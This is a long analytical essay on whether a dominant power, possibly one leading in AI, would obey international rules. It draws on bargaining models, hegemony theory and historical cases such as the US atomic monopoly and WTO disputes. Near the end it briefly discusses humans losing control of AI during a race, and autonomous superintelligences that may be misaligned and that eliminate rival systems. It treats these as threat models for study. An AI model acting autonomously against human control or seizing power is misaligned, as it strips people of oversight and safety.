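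Both states would have done better with a treaty that gave the declining state slightly more than 0.4 in every period. The rising state might sincerely offer one. But after the shift, the declining state will have no way to punish it for breaking the treaty. In the first model's terms, d will be too small, and the declining state knows this in advance.

The result depends on how fast power shifts and on what war costs:

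| Declining state's chance of winning | Cost of war to it | Fighting now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace, on the rising state's terms |

If the chance falls only to 0.45, fighting in the next period will still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 to the declining state. The rising state then has to leave it at least that much, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. The rising state can keep the peace by giving up 0.85 of the current prize.

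If war inflicts losses of 4.5 on the declining state, fighting is worth only 0.5 to it even now. The rising state can prevent war by offering half of the current prize, and from the next period on it need not offer anything. The declining state has avoided a war but is at the rising state's mercy. This may be closer to the position of nuclear-armed states, which could easily lose more in a war than they could possibly win.

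A slow decline also ends with the rising state conceding nothing. Suppose the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, while the cost of war stays at 1. Peace holds at every step, and the rising state concedes 0.85 in the first period and 0.05 less in each one after that, down to 0.50 in the eighth. From the ninth period on, it concedes nothing. Many people who worry about an AI race hope for gradual progress. In this model, gradual progress averts a preventive war but doesn't protect the weaker side afterwards.

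In Fearon's own version, the declining state makes the offers and war destroys a fraction f of the prize. Let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. Powell shows that if the states are patient enough, the declining one is sure to fight when Δ(1−f) is greater than f. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half of it, no fall is large enough. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. He shows that the same condition explains attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and wars over things, such as strategic territory, that would strengthen their owner in later bargaining.

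*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The reasoning is sound if the advantage would arrive quickly and the state that is behind can foresee it. It would be weaker if an attack would only delay that advantage.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory. It doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. In the worked example, the winner of the war gets the prize forever. Suppose instead that victory only delays the rising state by four periods, after which it dominates anyway. Four periods of the full prize are worth about 3.4, so a 0.5 chance of winning them, less the cost of the war, is worth about 0.7. The declining state would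 then rather take the whole prize this period than fight.

### The stationary bandit

The restraints described so far all depend on what others can do to the stronger party. The economist Mancur Olson thought a ruler nobody could remove would still have a reason to hold back.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, begins with roving bandits, who compete to steal whatever they can find. People invest and produce little because they expect the result to be stolen, which leaves little to steal. Both the bandits and their victims can be better off if one bandit settles down, drives out the others and collects regular taxes. This "stationary bandit" has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in his territory. Because he takes a share of everything people produce, he gains when they produce more. So he limits how much he takes, keeps the peace and pays for public goods.

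Suppose the ruler's subjects would produce 100 a year if he took nothing, and 1 less for every percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of 50 per cent they produce 50 and he collects 25, which is the most he can get year after year. At 60 per cent they produce 40 and he collects only 24. He could seize the whole 50 in a single year, but then nobody would plant or build anything again. If his discount factor δ is 0.9, taxing forever is worth 25/(1−0.9) = 250 to him and seizing everything is worth only 50, so he taxes.

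If he expects to fall from power soon, he puts less weight on the future. At δ = 0.3, taxing is worth only about 36, so he seizes everything. With these numbers, he switches from taxing to seizing when δ falls below 0.5. As in the first model, he gains an extra 25 now and loses 25 in each later year, but here the loss is his own forgone tax revenue, so nobody has to organise a punishment. The ruler will also pay for a road that costs 10 and raises output by 30, since he collects half of the increase.

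Olson gives a serious reason to doubt that a dominant party would simply plunder everyone. He argues that insecure rulers have the most reason to loot, and a decisive capability advantage would free its holder from fear of being overthrown by rivals. A state that expected to stay dominant would have a long time to benefit from other countries' prosperity, so it might well keep trade open, protect patents and put down wars between weaker states.

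But this describes rule by law. The ruler would keep his rules fairly stable, because people invest more when they know how much they can keep, but the rules would not bind him. He would set the tax at 50 per cent because that rate brings him the most revenue, although his subjects would surely prefer a lower one. No court could stop him from raising it in any year when he needed money badly. He would refuse to pay for a road that cost 10 and raised output by 15, because his half of the increase would be only 7.5.

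His restraint also covers only what affects his revenue. He loses nothing by jailing a critic or expelling a small religious minority if everyone else keeps working, and people who produce nothing he can tax have no protection. A dominant state could likewise keep trade rules that enriched it while ignoring limits on its own weapons or AI. It would keep even the trade rules only as long as it wanted what other countries produced.

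Olson didn't think autocrats were reliable. He argued that autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation because it is uncertain who will succeed the ruler. He thought lasting democracy requires the same conditions as secure property and contract rights. Dourado notes in *An Olsonian puzzle* that Olson also expected a self-interested majority to tax less than a stationary bandit would, which makes sense because its members pay the taxes as well as receiving them.

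### What the models leave out

All four models assume that each party cares only about what it gets, but most people and some governments keep some promises they could profitably break. A state that would gain 10 by breaking a rule, but counts breaking its word as a loss of 12, will keep the rule even when nobody can punish it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, observe that scholars usually explain law either by an authority that can punish or by people's natural taste for fairness. Once no authority can punish the strongest party, its compliance depends more on its own sense of fairness, and the others are back to relying on its character.

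Citizens' values are a better safeguard than the ruler's. Besley and Persson (2016), in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, model a society in which some citizens care enough about limits on the executive to rebel in defence of them, and the share of such citizens changes over time. Similarly, in the laboratory, some favoured players gave up a bribe to help the other player resist. Such values make resistance more likely, but it will fail if the ruler has become too strong for all the resisters together.

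The models of states also treat each state as one person. A president who has nothing to fear from abroad may still fear an election, a coup or a court. Desierto and Koyama (2026) write that the threat of being deposed keeps a ruler in check, and for a dominant state nearly all of that threat would come from inside. Rulers also depend on officials to carry out their orders. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) argues that officials who expect to answer for abuses later may refuse to commit them.

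Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, adds that even an autocrat can have reason to want limits on himself. Potential supporters know that once he is established, he will be tempted to stop rewarding them, so he may not be able to recruit them unless he accepts a court or council that can judge him. This restraint is stronger than the one Olson describes, because other people hold the ruler to it. But it protects his supporters, and the members of a domestic court or council might restrain a president's treatment of allies at home without having any interest in whether the country keeps a treaty with foreigners.

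Domestic politics can also cause an international war that would not have happened if each state had been a single actor. Powell describes a case in which this happens because rival factions inside a country can't commit to a division of power at home.

Finally, the worked examples assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Suppose the declining state in the third model expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.45, but thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that it will fall to 0.1. That is just enough to make it fight, though mainly because peace was only slightly better than war in the example to begin with. Better information would not always make war less likely. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary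 for war but not sufficient, and that when they are met, whether war breaks out is effectively a matter of chance.

Uncertainty can restrain the leader too. A state that thinks it probably has a decisive advantage can't easily test this without attacking someone. Suppose it could gain 10 by breaking a treaty, and it sees a 60 per cent chance that the others can't punish it and a 40 per cent chance that they can reduce its payoff by 5 in every later period. Its expected loss is 2 per period, or 18 in total at δ = 0.9, so it keeps the treaty. If it later becomes 90 per cent sure that the others can't punish it, the expected loss falls to 4.5 and it breaks the treaty, even though nobody's strength has changed.

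## Is order safer under one dominant state or among several?

Weingast's and Fearon's models suggest that rules weaken as one party outgrows the rest. But some economists and political scientists think order among states depends on a dominant one, because somebody has to make the rules and pay to enforce them. The two views are partly compatible, since "order" can mean either peace among the great powers or rules that bind the strongest of them. A dominant state could bring peace without accepting that the rules applied to it.

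### Does a dominant state supply rules or break them?

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Doing so meant keeping its market open to other countries' surplus goods, continuing to lend abroad in bad times, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford to but raised its tariffs instead.

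The underlying problem is who will pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose an open trading system is worth 100 to the world and costs 30 to maintain. A country that receives 40 of the benefit will pay the whole cost because it still gains 10. If ten countries receive 10 each, none will pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

Hegemonic stability theory holds that order is safer under one dominant state. Robert Gilpin extended it from trade to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a dominant state, usually one that has just won a major war, writes the rules and enforces them. Weaker states go along partly because they benefit and partly because they respect its strength. Over time the costs of leadership rise and other states grow faster, until one of them is strong enough to challenge the rules, often by war. For Gilpin, the dangerous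 period comes when the lead is shrinking. A decisive capability advantage might postpone that period for a very long time.

However, the arithmetic doesn't strictly require a single leader. Two countries that each receive 25 of the benefit could split the cost and gain 10 each, if each trusted the other to pay. A leader can also use its strength to make everyone else pay. Neither theory requires the leader to obey its own rules. Gilpin's leader writes rules that suit it, which is close to rule by law. Kindleberger expects more of his leader, which must keep its market open even when its own producers want protection, but nobody can force it to do so.

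Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, explained what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argues that unbalanced power is a danger to others whoever holds it. A dominant state may sincerely want peace and justice, but it will define both to its own liking. Its policy also becomes erratic when nothing threatens it. For example, he says the United States did little about Bosnia until a senator made the war an issue in the coming presidential election.

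Like Goldsmith's sceptics, Waltz thinks that strong states bend or break international law when they choose to, and that institutions last in their original form only while they serve the states that created them. For instance, the United States largely designed the postwar monetary system, but President Nixon abandoned its central rule in 1971 by refusing to exchange dollars for gold.

Waltz expected this kind of dominance to correct itself because dominant states take on too many tasks abroad and exhaust themselves, while weaker states arm or form alliances against them, as they did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. He admitted that his theory couldn't predict how long this would take, which makes the theory hard to refute. He was right about the rise of China, but Japan has not built the nuclear weapons he thought it would eventually want. Such balancing works only if the weaker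 states can catch up or combine. Under a decisive capability advantage they could do neither in time, so Waltz's reasons for fearing a dominant state would still apply, without the correction he expected.

### Was the world more peaceful after 1991?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no rival of similar strength. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that this arrangement was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. He reasoned that no other state would start a contest for leadership that it could not hope to win. The United States could settle quarrels among other states because everyone knew which side would win once it joined in. Second-tier states would lose less by siding with it than by opposing it. Wohlforth attributed the peace to the distribution of power rather than to American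 virtue, whereas the political scientist John Ikenberry credits the institutions through which the United States led.

Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. But he points out that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011. To compare this period with earlier ones, he counts "great-power years", so a year with five great powers counts five times. The last row of the table divides his count of wars by calendar years instead.

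| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Such wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Unipolarity is easily the most warlike system by Monteiro's measure, but the multipolar period was worse by calendar year and included both world wars. The bipolar period had the fewest wars on either measure, though it carried a risk of nuclear war that these figures don't measure. The unipolar column rests on one country and four wars, and the war in Afghanistan accounts for 11 of the 13 years at war. Monteiro himself says the period is too short to test his theory.

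Monteiro's explanation of the wars is more useful than the count. A small state threatened by one of several great powers can look to another for protection, but a small state that defies the only great power has no such protector. It can't be sure what the dominant power will tolerate, so it may arm itself or test the limits, and the dominant power may then attack it. If the dominant power loses interest and withdraws, wars between other major states become more likely. Monteiro thinks a new unipolar power will probably begin by trying to dominate and may withdraw later, as the burden of its wars grows.

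Monteiro limits his theory to a dominant power whose control is incomplete. Nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, can still deter it. If it could control how every other state behaved abroad, he would call the system hierarchical, and his theory would no longer apply. A decisive capability advantage would create a hierarchical system. Russia and China would be in roughly the same position as minor powers in his theory, unable to deter the dominant power and with nobody to turn to.

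### The American nuclear monopoly

The years from 1945 to 1949 may be the closest any state has come to such an advantage. According to declassified American figures, the United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A large crew needed about two days to assemble each of the early bombs. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, but it was still far from parity at the end of 1950, when it had about five bombs and the United States had about 300. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025) is therefore wrong to describe Soviet scientists as achieving parity after roughly four years.

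In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

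The Baruch Plan is a clear case of a commitment problem. Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the United States still had its bombs. In return they would have received a promise that the United States would disarm later, and even if it had kept that promise, only the Americans would have known how to build more bombs. American leaders feared that if they disarmed first, the Soviet Union would build bombs in secret. A leading state may therefore sincerely offer to bind itself and still fail to persuade its rival.

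In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. In January 1948, when Britain badly needed American economic aid, it agreed to give up its say over the use of the bomb. The United States was strong enough to negotiate away the consent requirement, so it did not have to break it.

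Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic country would destroy the atomic facilities of any power it did not fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman never adopted such a policy.

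Moral revulsion was one of several reasons the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its own nuclear monopoly. The country had sent most of its soldiers home. Its officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, and the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Above all, they doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without making the Soviet Union surrender. Monteiro doesn't count these years as unipolar because the Soviet army was the strongest in Eurasia. NSC-68, a secret policy paper written for Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war because it would not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant.

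The American nuclear monopoly probably did not give the United States a decisive advantage. It didn't stop Communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin later that year. Truman's advisers had practical as well as moral reasons not to attack the Soviet Union, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a government with only moral reasons would act.

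### How the United States treated rules that got in its way

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming rebels against its government. When the court decided it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken the rules against force and intervention and owed reparations. The United States paid nothing and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government.

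The world was still bipolar at the time, so the case counts against Oppenheim's hope that a balance of power makes law effective. The Soviet Union could deter an attack on itself, but it could not make the United States obey a court in a dispute with a small neighbour. Waltz finds little sign of American self-restraint in a century of dealings with Central America, where no other power restrained the United States.

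In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from attacking and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. It had no authorisation from the UN Security Council, where Russia and China could have vetoed it. An international commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, arguing that earlier Council resolutions still allowed it. Most international lawyers disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the war illegal. In both cases the United States tried to justify itself to others and did not claim to be exempt from the UN Charter's ban on force, but the ban didn't stop it from going to war.

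The best evidence that order is safer among several powers comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). If a state loses a case there and doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. The United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 and lost the resulting case in November 2003. The European Union was ready to impose tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods, and President Bush removed the steel tariffs the next month. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda also won a case against the United States over restrictions on online gambling. The WTO let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not comply.

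This is roughly what the model of repeated dealings predicts. The European Union could impose a large loss for breaking a rule (*d*), while Antigua could impose almost none. Retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because after many other rulings the United States changed its practices before anyone had retaliated, though often late.

The United States later disabled the WTO's Appellate Body instead. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to stop the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. The United States did this after losing cases about a later set of steel and aluminium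 tariffs.

The United States was probably more dominant in 2003 than in 2019, when China was much stronger. Yet it obeyed the WTO's steel ruling in 2003, the year it invaded Iraq, and shut down the WTO's appeals system in 2019. Its compliance seems to have depended more on the issue, and on who could retaliate, than on its overall power.

In *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005), the lawyer Nico Krisch explains why dominant states both use international law and resist it. They want law because it makes their position look legitimate and is easier than using force every time. But law also treats states as formal equals, which limits what dominant states can do. So they use it where it helps, try to make it less equal, and withdraw from it where they can't. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the International Criminal Court while using Security Council resolutions to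 impose counterterrorism duties on every state. It has also used its domestic law to judge other countries' conduct and penalise those that fall short. Krisch mostly describes rule by law, but the dominant state has to accept some limits in return for legitimacy, and other states can sometimes hold it to its own arguments.

None of these leads was decisive. After 1991, Russia and China could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and the United States wanted trade and military bases that only other countries could provide. The record therefore shows only how one strong democracy behaved when others could still do it some harm. The United States often ignored rules that only weak states wanted to enforce, which is a bad sign for a world in which all the other states are weak.

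In January 2026 Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the story of a rules-based order had always been partly false. He said countries like his had known that the strongest exempted themselves from the rules when convenient, but had gone along because American dominance provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. This is roughly the bargain that Kindleberger and Gilpin describe. Carney thought it had ended, and urged middle powers to act together. At the same meeting President Macron of France warned of a world without rules, where only the law of the strongest counts. The United States was then threatening tariffs on European allies that opposed its attempt to acquire Greenland.

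Carney also wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres). A coalition of middle powers could give a leading state more to lose by breaking rules, as long as that state still needed something from the coalition's members.

### Would one leader in AI be safer than several?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a single leader in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner complete military dominance. He doesn't think a treaty could prevent this, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and each side would be tempted to race ahead in secret. He considers Cold War arms control more stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating would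 not have changed much.

So he wants the United States and its allies to get well ahead. He argues that a two-month lead would force them to race without stopping for safety, while a two-year lead would let them slow down at critical moments. Once it was clear they would win, they could offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

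Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a somewhat similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that the lead could become durable and produce an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. A coalition might restrain its strongest member somewhat, but perhaps not for long if that member controlled the best AI.

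Both plans are versions of hegemonic stability theory and share its weakness, which is that nothing would make the leader keep its promises once it had a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner's deal therefore faces Fearon's commitment problem, so China might attack or sabotage the American project before it gains that lead. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes an early offer would reduce it. He also writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power", and looks to the American founders' system of competing institutions for protection. That is a good argument for checks on whoever wins, including the United States, but his plan doesn't specify what would check the United States from outside.

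*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing for such a lead. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, possibly a nuclear one. Or humans might lose control of the AI, because each side would cut corners on safety.

They think Aschenbrenner assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China launched a preventive war, and then either intimidate the Chinese government or disarm it with acceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Even if all this happened, an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

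Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over data centres that seem harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving very fast.

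They also doubt that there is a race yet, because China does not obviously act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They recommend cooperation on safety research, and think that even research by one state alone would help if it shared the results, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

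Rendall and colleagues argue persuasively against trying to win, but they don't show that several equal powers would be safe. Equal powers can race too, and a close race is what Aschenbrenner fears. They accept that one reckless or malevolent state could spoil an agreement, and that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Much depends on whether China is racing or would start if the United States slowed down.

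In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a different case, in which the great powers are superintelligent AI systems acting on their own and humans are bystanders. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. They therefore tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, unless the several are likely to fight long wars with human civilian casualties.

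The comparison depends on the systems being independent. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If developers trained all ten in much the same way, the systems might all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and the chance would again be close to 10 per cent. An aligned minority would also have to be strong enough to protect people who, like Hume's weak creatures, could not protect themselves.

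Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether several systems would survive at all. In their simplest model, the first system eliminates the second if

A < L + D,

where A is the time it needs to prepare an attack, L is how far behind the second system started, and D is the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second system has no chance. The model assumes that the first system will attack as soon as it can. For states, that is the very thing in dispute, since the United States had four years in which to attack the Soviet Union and did not.

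*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* is less pessimistic about a monopoly. In its model, competition among superintelligences limits how much each can take from humans, because humans can move to a rival. But a superintelligence with no rivals would also limit what it took if it had a long-term interest in what humans produce, like Olson's stationary bandit and with the same limits.

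The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) for a system of mutual restraints, in which institutions tie the parties together so that none can overpower the rest. He offers this as an alternative to both a single ruler and an unregulated balance of power. He draws on an older republican tradition that saw people's security threatened by unrestrained neighbours under anarchy and by an unrestrained ruler under hierarchy. His main example is the United States before the Civil War, where the states had a common government but kept their own militias.

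Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to AI in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024). Mutual restraints improve on a simple balance of power because inspectors, shared control and agreed procedures can reduce the fear that makes equals race or attack first. But Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh as writing that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. If that is right, other states could not restrain its owner once it existed. They would have to build restraints into the project while they were still strong enough to insist on them, for instance by requiring several governments to approve each major use.

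## Could AI give one state a lead that others cannot close?

Nobody could restrain the owner of the godlike superintelligence that Deudney and Singh describe, unless a rival soon had one too. The leading AI developers are now only months apart. A lead of months could become a decisive capability advantage only if it grew, or at least lasted, while everyone else tried to catch up.

A lead in AI might grow by itself. Better systems can do more of the research that produces the next systems, so the developer with the best systems may improve fastest. If each improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is an "intelligence explosion". Later, AI could design and run robots that build more robots, chips and power stations. The research loop has already begun in both the US and China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and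 Chinese developers all said their models were speeding up their research.

Other forces shrink a lead. Rivals buy, copy or steal what the leader has invented. The leader slows down as easy discoveries run out, while followers are still making them. Construction also takes time, however capable the designer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

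### How far ahead is the United States?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall within that range but differ on the trend. In spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder noted that an independent index showed a steady gap and that the agency probably has its own political agenda. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster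 Than Before*. By late November the gap seemed to be growing again, and Tom's Hardware suggested it might reach nine months. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so the lag can look longer or shorter depending on which models one compares, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7 per cent in April. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent early in the year. These figures are hard to interpret because a few points on a benchmark can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

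The American lead in computing power is larger. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. (GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models.) The United States has since made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips elsewhere in Asia. Brookings judges that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if computing power and the race to human-level AI alone decided the outcome. But China is concentrating more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines, which could matter a great deal if industrial growth proves more important than having the best model.

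Chinese developers may also have kept up partly through "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a better one. Three American security agencies accused them of this in September, The Korea Times reported, but several Chinese labs deny it. American developers have since strengthened their defences, so the next year or so should show how much of China's progress depended on copying.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows roughly how much a lead of months matters in one field, cybersecurity. In spring 2026 it found software vulnerabilities that others had missed, according to JPMorganChase. If Chinese developers trail by Epoch's average lag, they would match it towards the end of the year. They might need longer, because CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro especially weak in cybersecurity, and Tom's Hardware still singled out the field as a Chinese weakness in November. Months of sole access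 to such a model would be valuable to a spy agency. But defenders can use the same model to repair their software, and nothing suggests that it let the United States impose its will on China. It did not give Anthropic power over the US government either, which forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks in June.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson sets war aside and asks whether a state could gain a decisive advantage just by becoming rich. The leader would not have to attack anyone or break an international norm. This is a problem for a legal order because no treaty forbids a country to grow, so if Grotius was right about preventive war, other states could not lawfully use force to stop it.

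Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks this could change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates physical as well as mental work. Output could then buy more labour, in the form of computers and robots, and this labour would produce more output. He illustrates the result with the equation

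Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose k = 0.01 and one country starts with twice the output of the other. The larger grows at 2 per cent a year to begin with, and the smaller at 1 per cent.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
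| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit. But before then, a twofold lead becomes overwhelming even though both countries act the same way.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow more like one big economy, so we should compare trading blocs. The United States has about 25 per cent of world output, and if the countries that produce the other 75 per cent traded together without it, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone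 else's, its share would rise to a little over 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in several countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before trade ended would still have more than half afterwards, and the loss might be brief if economies were doubling every year or faster. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

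A bloc of allies could also split, because if 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as liberal democracy might hold the bloc together. Its weaker members would still be in much the same position as the favoured group in Weingast's game, helping a stronger party that might not need them later.

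Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others, more seriously than any other objection. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Their systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales against the wishes of its own companies. Davidson thinks the actors most likely to try this are a US-led bloc extending today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries, and a small group that had seized power in a coup. Such a group would already have overthrown the rule of law at home.

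The leader might also seize resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than the rest. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could grab more than 90 per cent of those resources. Other countries might see the danger and limit it to a 60 per cent share, but he finds it plausible that the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Either way, a country that temporarily had 90 per cent of output could take 90 per cent of the new resources and make its lead permanent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but breaking it could be extremely profitable, and lawyers disagree about how it applies to extracting resources.

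Davidson describes his conclusions as tentative. He thinks the leading country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world with a well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He is unsure whether it would make that effort, or whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output. He also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

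### Would leaks keep up with the leader?

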